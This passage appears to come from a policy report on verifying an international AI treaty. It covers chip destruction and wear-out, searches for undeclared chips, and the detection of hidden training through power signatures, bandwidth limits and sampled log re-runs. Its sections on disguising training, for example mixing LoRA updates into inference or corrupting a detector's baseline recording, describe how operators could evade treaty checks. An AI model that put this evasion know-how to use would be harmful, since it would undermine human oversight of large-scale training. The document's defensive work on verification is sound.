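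Destroying chips is much more effective alongside a production moratorium, because owners could otherwise replace them with newly made ones. It is also the most expensive option to reverse if governments later decide that they removed too many.

### Waiting for chips to wear out

If production stopped, the number of working chips would fall even if nobody removed any. Suppose a stock of *S* chips loses a fraction *f* each year. After *n* years, the number left is:

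*S*(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that a Meta study of its Llama model found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. At that rate, 12.5 million of 20 million chips would still work after five years, and 7.8 million after ten.

Estimates of the failure rate vary widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 30 per cent a year, based on the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Those chips lasted 2.8 years on average. The software engineer Goedecke cites an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years, which works out to at most about 3.7 per cent a year.

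| Annual failure rate | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | University cluster, in Goedecke | 83% | 69% | 18 years |
| 9% | Meta's Llama study, in Gulf News | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 30% | Titan supercomputer, in *GATE* | 17% | 3% | 2 years |

The highest failure rate, from Titan, is probably a poor guide because Titan's chips were much older designs and some failed unusually early. The replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so the rate varied even on the same machine.

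The 9 per cent figure may also be too high for this purpose. It matches the roughly 220 interruptions that Meta blamed on GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and a chip that interrupts a training run may still work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Operators could clear many serious errors by resetting the chip or restarting the server. One server returned to service after a 23-hour recovery of this kind.

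Repairs slow the decline further. If technicians can fix a share *r* of the failed chips, the yearly loss falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *r*). Repairing half the failures in the 9 per cent case would cut the loss to 4.5 per cent, and the stock would take 15 years to halve instead of seven. At a 9 per cent failure rate, the Shenzhen company's 500 repairs a month could fix all the chips that fail each year in a stock of about 67,000.

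Repairs need parts, however, and a moratorium would eventually make those scarce. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems, and that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, losses at that rate would have reached 22 to 46 per cent in a year. A treaty that controlled spare parts and vendor repairs could therefore take chips out of use considerably faster.

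Owners could also make their chips last longer by using them less. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, reports that an unnamed Google architect estimates data-centre GPUs last only one to three years and advises that a lower utilisation rate extends their lives. A state could go further and run half its chips while keeping the rest as spares.

Companies' usual replacement schedules are a poor guide to how long chips would last under a moratorium, because owners often retire chips that still work. Epoch AI puts a typical AI chip's lifespan at three to six years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more per kilowatt from newer chips, so running an old one may become uneconomic. That reason to retire working chips would disappear if nobody made newer ones. Owners already keep some old chips for a long time. Goedecke notes that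 Google has reported eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the generation before the H100.

Waiting for chips to wear out would, on its own, be a slow way to stop large-scale training. If 9 per cent of its chips failed each year, a site with 700,000 H100s would take more than 20 years to shrink to 100,000, and the remaining chips could still repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run in 110 days. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level, about 67 per cent of the chips would have to fail each year to cancel out the gain.

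### Which chips to remove

An order to remove AI chips has to define them, which is as hard as defining them for a production moratorium. For simplicity, Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres. American officials have already had to revise those criteria once because of the difficulty of defining the chips.

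Gaming cards make it hard to decide which existing chips a rule should cover. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, scores about 5,300 on the draft treaty's measure of speed, about a third of the H100's score. Forty-eight of them in one building would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, as would 51 A100s. A rule that covered only the newest data-centre chips would miss both collections, while one that covered every chip at least as fast as an RTX 4090 would apply to computers in many people's homes.

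People can also combine chips over the internet. Fortune (2025) quotes a note from the investment research firm Yardeni about "distributed AI", which links unused chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency servers. Yardeni could not say how many GPUs people were connecting, and noted that such networks can be slower than a single data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies or whistleblowers would notice a large-scale attempt to gather consumer chips. But if such networks became good enough for dangerous training, removing data-centre chips would no longer be sufficient.

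Nobody has a convincing plan for what to do if consumer hardware can run dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how an "Off Switch" would work in that case as an open research question. Barnett and colleagues say that controls on consumer hardware don't even have working prototypes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. The *Tentative Draft* aims to prevent the problem by restricting research into training methods designed for consumer hardware.

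Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by removing only clusters above the draft treaty's size limit, whatever chips they contained. But that rule would apply to machines that do useful work besides AI. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters it covers, and Delta runs scientific simulations as well as AI. Owners could also try to evade the rule by splitting up their clusters. The draft treaty forbids this, but inspectors might not notice it.

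How much harm a mistake does depends on whether governments switch chips off or destroy them. They can switch a university's machine back on if they turned it off unnecessarily, but if they shred it during a production moratorium, the university may not get another for decades. It would make sense to switch off a wide range of chips and destroy a much narrower one, beginning with data-centre chips that have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

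### Lessons from chemical and nuclear disarmament

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a precedent for supervised destruction. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and had destroyed all of them by July 2023, supervised by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention originally allowed ten years for this work, but it took 26. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after the extended deadline of 2012.

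The delays in destroying chemical weapons are a poor guide to how long destroying chips would take. Chemical agents can kill the workers who destroy them and people who live nearby, so governments had to build special plants and overcome local opposition. A machine can crush a chip in seconds, but the number of chips would make the work difficult. Destroying 20 million in ten years would mean identifying and certifying about 5,500 a day.

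The convention also failed in a more worrying way, because Syria did not declare all its weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to ship out and destroy. Inspectors confirmed that everything it had declared was destroyed. But in April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. A government could easily leave chips off its declaration too, and it would find them easier to explain if they were discovered, because chips have so many legal uses.

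The other precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Scher and colleagues say this required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The treaty took effect in 1994, and both sides met the limits by the 2001 deadline after hundreds of inspections. Some disputes about compliance were still unresolved when the treaty expired in 2009.

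Verification under START I relied on objects being large and few. The United States cut up more than 300 B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them. A shredded AI chip would not be visible from space, so inspectors would have to watch the shredding in person. The treaty was also less thorough than its warhead limits suggest, because it counted warheads by the missiles and bombers that carried them and let either side store the warheads it removed.

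Both treaties dealt with government-owned weapons that had no commercial use, whereas most AI chips belong to companies that earn money from them. These companies would therefore have a much stronger reason to hide chips, fight the order in court or delay handing them over than an army has to keep old nerve gas.

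## Finding undeclared chips

Governments can destroy or monitor only the chips they know about, so both approaches fail if a state can hide enough of them. Less than 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run within months.

The problem is greatest when an agreement starts. If factories stop making AI chips, or inspectors follow each new one to a declared site, hidden stocks can't grow much afterwards. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, inspectors then need to search only for chips that existed at the start. But nobody has a complete list of those chips, and a state that planned to cheat could set some aside during the negotiations. Scher and colleagues therefore want intelligence agencies to start locating chips before the agreement takes effect. They think large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but could appear as governments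 recognise how much superintelligence would affect the balance of power.

Each government would have to find the chips on its own territory, which it can do with reporting laws, company records and the police. Other governments would then have to make sure it wasn't hiding any. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

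### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that an agreement must control any hardware that could be used to break it. Governments must therefore keep monitored chips from doing prohibited work, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by the problem each one addresses. They list 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored chips, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. Seven of the proposals would put inspectors in data centres, six would use satellites and five would protect whistleblowers. Two of the eight, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measure for finding hidden chips. The totals depend partly on how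 finely the researchers divided the measures, but they suggest that finding hidden chips has received less attention.

Koopmanschap and Barten then ask how small a facility could become before each set of measures stopped working. Size makes little difference to controlling monitored chips, because inspectors check each chip and can cut the power if they are still unsure. It also makes little difference to tracking new chips, and governments can halt production if tracking fails. There is no such fallback for hidden chips, because nobody can switch off a data centre they haven't found. Smaller facilities also look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

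They conclude that detection will fail first. They estimate that governments could find most undisguised facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but would be much worse at finding smaller ones. If a state concealed its facilities, others could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

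Whether this is good enough depends on how much training an agreement allows. Four of the eight proposals limit total training, at levels from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. Under the same assumptions as before, 100,000 H100s would take almost four months to exceed the highest limit, while 1,000 H100s would exceed the lowest in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore need to find much smaller clusters under a strict limit.

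A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours but would need three years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run. Current methods might therefore expose most secret training at today's largest scale, though they could not reliably enforce the draft treaty's limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and only specialised AI chips, so legal disputes or clusters of gaming cards could make the search harder than they suggest. They don't recommend concentrating research on detection, because progress on the other two problems may be easier.

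### How many chips outsiders can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Epoch AI's records of chip sales through the end of 2025. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its ownership figures measure computing power in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

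Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of this hardware at the end of 2025. Many of the remaining owners are respectable businesses, such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and had 850 megawatts of data centres. Others are research laboratories and companies with government-backed projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

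That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 11 days, but they would draw more than a gigawatt, as much as the largest data centres in the world, so a state with a million hidden chips would probably have to spread them over many sites.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's ownership records don't show which country each chip is in, and a smuggled chip may still be listed under its first buyer. Assuming that installation takes about three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other four million would have been in warehouses, with server makers or waiting to be switched on. At the start of an agreement, inspectors would have to find such chips through paperwork and people, because switched-off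 chips give off no heat.

Public researchers have become much better at finding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46 per cent of operating AI computing power on 3 December 2026, although the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI says its database covered 96 sites by late November.

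Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, company announcements, building permits and commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can also use spies and intercepted communications, so they should be able to find more. But most of the sites are in the United States, where companies advertise their projects and local governments publish permits. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would not make this information public.

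Outsiders have had some success in China too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which appears to have the computing power of roughly 80,000 H100s.

### What satellites can see

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI distinguishes it by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers once read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for cleared land, found some large buildings and identified them by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

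Cooling is the most useful clue, but it becomes less distinctive as a facility gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

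A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to investigate. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

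The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. But the sample's only four sites below 10 megawatts had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

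The test is also weak evidence of how well a worldwide search would work. A program that recognises every large data centre may also flag thousands of factories, which inspectors would have to rule out. The test doesn't show how well the program would recognise disguised data centres either. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

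Some large sites may escape notice even without a disguise. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Better hardware will also let a state fit more computing power into a site of the same size. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 in two years. A production moratorium would largely prevent this, because a state could hide only chips that already existed.

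Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but they still show only the outside of a building. Unlike satellites, they also need permission to enter a country's airspace, unless they fly secretly.

### Electricity and fuel

A data centre running AI chips uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records could therefore help inspectors find one. Scher and colleagues say that governments may be willing to share these records because they are less sensitive than most intelligence. Inspectors could then visit sites with unusually high consumption, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres.

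Many other sites use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. A hidden cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would be among millions of ordinary customers with similar consumption.

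Utility records also won't reveal a site that generates its own power, though its fuel supply may. The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gives the example of Cheyenne Mountain, an American military complex whose diesel generators could probably power around 10,000 advanced AI chips. It estimates that those chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and that 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks.

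These figures may be slightly low. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a 10-megawatt site would burn about 60,000 litres a day, which is more than one large tanker carries. Either way, the tanker traffic would be conspicuous over months or years of training, but less so during a run of a day or two, which is long enough for 10,000 chips to break the draft treaty's limit.

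Nuclear power would not require regular fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130. They think a state might therefore be able to generate a lot of power in secret. The website essay expresses less concern, because governments already have experience watching for new nuclear plants.

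Putting a data centre underground would hide the building, but the site would still need digging, power and cooling. Western intelligence agencies discovered Iran's uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow before it opened, and their governments exposed it in 2009. So agencies can find large underground projects, though nobody knows how many they have missed. Sensors near a suspected site could also pick up vibrations from its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, because they only work close to the site.

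### Sales records and informants

Sales records can reveal groups of chips too small to show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues would require chip designers, server makers and distributors to hand over several years of records. Officials would compare the records with the chips owners had declared and ask about any difference. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records, so companies would not have to show them every sale.

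These records are most useful when the supplier is outside the country under suspicion. The United States can require Nvidia to show its accounts, but it would need China's cooperation to see Huawei's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking at the suppliers of other equipment as well, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. It also suggests checking the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

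People who work on a secret project may report it. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and void any contract that forbids them to report a violation. Nuclear treaties have no equivalent protection for informants, according to Scher and colleagues. The asylum offer has some precedent in a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

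The draft includes no financial rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that such rewards might attract more reports but that governments may see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification, even for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about small sites, because fewer people work at them. Their view seems more plausible for a cluster of 16, which a handful of loyal employees could run. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers, any of whom might report it.

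### Challenge inspections

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors could visit only declared data centres. The draft treaty therefore allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice.

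A member state can request an inspection if it has credible evidence of a violation. If the treaty's Executive Council approves the request, the host government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors.

Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. That is too few for a random search, because there are hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts and thousands of smaller ones. Inspectors would need satellite images, sales records or informants to decide where to go.

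A more serious weakness is that the United States and China both sit on the Executive Council, and either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The rule is stronger in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this part of their draft. There, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no state had requested such an inspection by the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022.

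A veto would at least make other governments suspicious, and the draft lets the United States and China keep gathering intelligence independently. But suspicion is much weaker grounds for sanctions than a photograph of the chips. If the two countries want to be able to check each other, they would do better to give up this veto.

The methods differ in how much they depend on the host state:

| Method | Does it need the host state's consent? | Main weakness |
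|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Small sites look ordinary |
| Drones and aircraft | Yes, unless they fly secretly | They show only the outside |
| Electricity records | Yes | They miss sites with their own power |
| Sales records | Only for suppliers in that state | They show the buyer, not the location |
| Whistleblowers | No, but the state may punish them | Few people know about a small site |
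| Challenge inspections | Yes | Inspectors need to know where to look |

The draft also forbids members from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, or deliberately hiding anything from it. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have had similar rules. The rule can't prevent concealment, but it makes concealment itself a violation, so other governments could respond before proving what was hidden.

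### Gathering chips into declared sites

Consolidating chips into declared facilities narrows the search, because any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside those facilities is then illegal. Article V of the draft allows 120 days for the consolidation.

Large data centres could usually stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours. To encourage owners to declare their chips, governments could offer them cheap electricity or offer to buy the chips.

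Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters might take longer, because the declared sites may need more space. They say a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is well below the size they are confident governments can find.

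They also describe a staged alternative that starts with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters that governments must have found | Time for the smallest of these to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

Most chips are in a small number of large data centres, so this schedule would quickly bring most of the world's AI computing power under monitoring, even though inspectors would reach most clusters later. It would also let inspectors begin where their methods work best. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips.

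The deadlines closely match the time the smallest cluster in each group needs to break the training limit, but larger clusters in the same group could break it much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours, but governments would have until day 10 to find it. A cluster of 90 H100s could reach the same total in 130 days and might remain unmonitored for two years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged schedule gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Article V's single deadline leaves less time to hide small clusters, but governments may be unable to meet it. They could combine the two approaches by requiring owners to declare every cluster immediately and inspecting the largest first. An owner who missed the declaration deadline would already be breaking the rules, even if inspectors didn't arrive for months.

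### Searching under a ban and under monitoring

Under a ban on all AI chips, any cluster would be illegal, so an electrician who found a room full of AI servers would know enough to report it. Under monitoring, the electrician would also need to know whether the owner had declared the servers. Inspectors could check a register, but most people who encounter AI chips at work could not.

Lawful trade would also make illegal purchases, repairs and orders for cooling equipment harder to detect. The draft treaty's exemption for small clusters would have the same effect, since someone could buy 63 legal sets of 16 H100s and combine them into an illegal cluster of about 1,000. A ban that covered existing chips would end nearly all of this trade, and any that continued would be much easier to notice. A production moratorium would help less, because people could still trade existing chips.

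Neither kind of ban would make satellite images or electricity records much easier to interpret, because ordinary data centres would still host websites and store files, and they also need cooling and steady power.

Monitoring has an advantage over a ban at the start of an agreement, when undeclared chips are hardest to find. Owners who declare their chips under monitoring can keep earning money from them. A ban would take the chips away, so more owners would have a reason to hide them, unless governments compensated them well. The big technology companies would struggle to hide chips because their purchases and data centres are well known, but smaller owners might try.

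Governments would also have more to gain from hiding chips under a ban. If every other country had destroyed its AI chips, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s would have the most powerful AI cluster in the world. Under monitoring, its rivals would still have much larger declared sites, which they could use for training if they caught it cheating.

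## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors know how many chips a cluster at a declared site has, but not what the chips are doing. Finding out is difficult because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, and an operator that wants to cheat controls the building, the software and the staff.

Researchers call the general approach compute accounting. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, inspectors add up the chip time they have verified and check that the remainder is too little to allow a violation. They can verify chip time by confirming that the chips did a particular permitted job, or by showing that the chips could not have taken part in large-scale training, whatever else they were doing.

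The lower the training limit, the more of a site's chip time inspectors must verify. Under the same assumptions as before, a site with 100,000 H100s would need 110 days, or 30 per cent of a year, to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run. If inspectors verified more than 70 per cent of the site's work over a year, the operator could not hide such a run in that time. But the site would need less than three hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so enforcing that limit would mean verifying more than 99.97 per cent of the year's work. Several of the methods below might reach 70 per cent, but nobody has shown that any of them can reach 99.97 per cent at a working data centre.

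### Inspectors and cameras

The simplest method is to send inspectors and guards to the data centre. The inspectors count the chips and check a random sample against the register. Cameras monitor the racks so that nobody can add, remove or rewire chips unnoticed, and guards from both sides control what enters and leaves. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin within a year and joint control of the entrances within two, largely using the fences and cameras that data centres already have.

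Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating, so inspectors would also need to read the code. With full access, they could tell training from inference without any new technology. They would still have to make sure the chips were running the code they had read.

Governments and companies will resist giving inspectors this much access, because it could expose their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

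Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. On-chip mechanisms would take over some of their work once they were secure enough, which would allow fewer inspections and more permitted uses.

### Recognising training from electricity use

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In training, a chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference uses only the forward pass. When many chips train together, they all pause at the same time to exchange results, often about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls regularly.

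Several studies in 2026 tested whether inspectors could recognise these patterns when an operator tried to hide them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU and built a program to recognise training. Over five rounds, they invented ways to fool the program, then improved it. The final version was right 98.2 per cent of the time. They also tested how well it handled unfamiliar disguises, by leaving each of 20 families of disguise in turn out of the examples it learned from. It caught 15 of the families at least 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguises.

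These readings come from software on the operator's own machines, so an operator could forge them or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not encountered.

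Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways. Their program detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When the operator mixed these small updates into long stretches of inference, the program detected between 48 and 88 per cent of cases. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which a determined government could tolerate.

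Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else, instead of looking for training. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running an approved model, and record the electrical signature. After that, they would only need to compare new measurements with the recording.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one H200 over 23.4 hours. The program was given examples of permitted work only, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

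The weak point is the original recording of permitted work, which sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely, and the program raised no alarm that anything was wrong. He recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run some known training to check that the alarm still works. That training has to resemble what an operator might hide, because the corrupted program still caught undisguised training.

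False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors at a large site. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 separate monitors would raise about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for unusual activity on many chips at once. Even a correct alarm shows only that the work is undeclared, and a scientific simulation can trigger it as easily as training can. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors ask about before accusing anyone.

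Inspectors could measure the power supply of a whole building instead of fitting a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked well. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model.

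These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations and small tests. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together, while Kimpson used one chip and an AI model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to his detector, whereas a government's would.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by slowing the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The operator would install suitable network equipment, and inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras to monitor them, so nobody would have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year using existing technology.

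The method works because groups of chips usually have to exchange a lot of data during training. Each group processes different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter. The groups then combine their gradients before they start the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient stored in 16-bit numbers contains 16 trillion bits. At 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty counts linked chips as one cluster, sending one gradient takes:

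1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits per second = 640 seconds

Under this limit, a training step that would otherwise take five seconds takes 645, so the run is 129 times slower. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations take at least 100 times as long, and this would meet that target.

Inference sends much less data because users only need the answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that a chatbot sends about 200 bytes of overhead with each token (a word or part of a word). A group of chips producing 100,000 tokens a second would need about 160 megabits per second, less than 1 per cent of the link. Inspectors could lower the limit to 250 megabits per second without affecting this service, and a gradient would then take almost 18 hours to send.

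The calculation assumes that developers send the full gradient after every step, but they can compress it or send it less often, as they would for training spread over many sites. If they cut the data a hundredfold, sending it would take 6.4 seconds instead of 640. Strict limits would also interfere with permitted services that send images or video.

Slow links also don't stop training inside a single group. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days, although it would need more than 200 years to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run. Bandwidth limits are therefore much better at preventing training at today's largest scale than at enforcing the draft treaty's threshold. To enforce the threshold, inspectors would need smaller groups or another way to check what each group was doing.

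### Re-running samples of declared work

Operators could keep a log of every job, including the code, data and everything else needed to repeat it. Inspectors would choose entries at random and re-run them in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the declared work had probably taken place. The trusted data centre would report only whether each entry passed, so inspectors would not have to see the operator's code.

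Inspectors can catch a dishonest log by checking a small part of it. Suppose a share *q* of the entries is false and inspectors check *k* of them. Each entry has a probability of 1 − *q* of being genuine, so the probability of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a log in which 0.1 per cent of the entries are false. Checking 3,200 entries would give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, however long the log was. The table shows how many checks they would need for a 95 per cent chance, and how long a site with 100,000 H100s would take to break the draft treaty's limit using only the falsely declared time.

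| False share of the log | Checks needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 28 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 117 days |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 13 months |

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each entry independently, that the operator can't predict their choices, and that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If re-running exposed a false entry only half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. The table also converts the share of false entries into chip time, which assumes that all entries represent equal amounts of computing.

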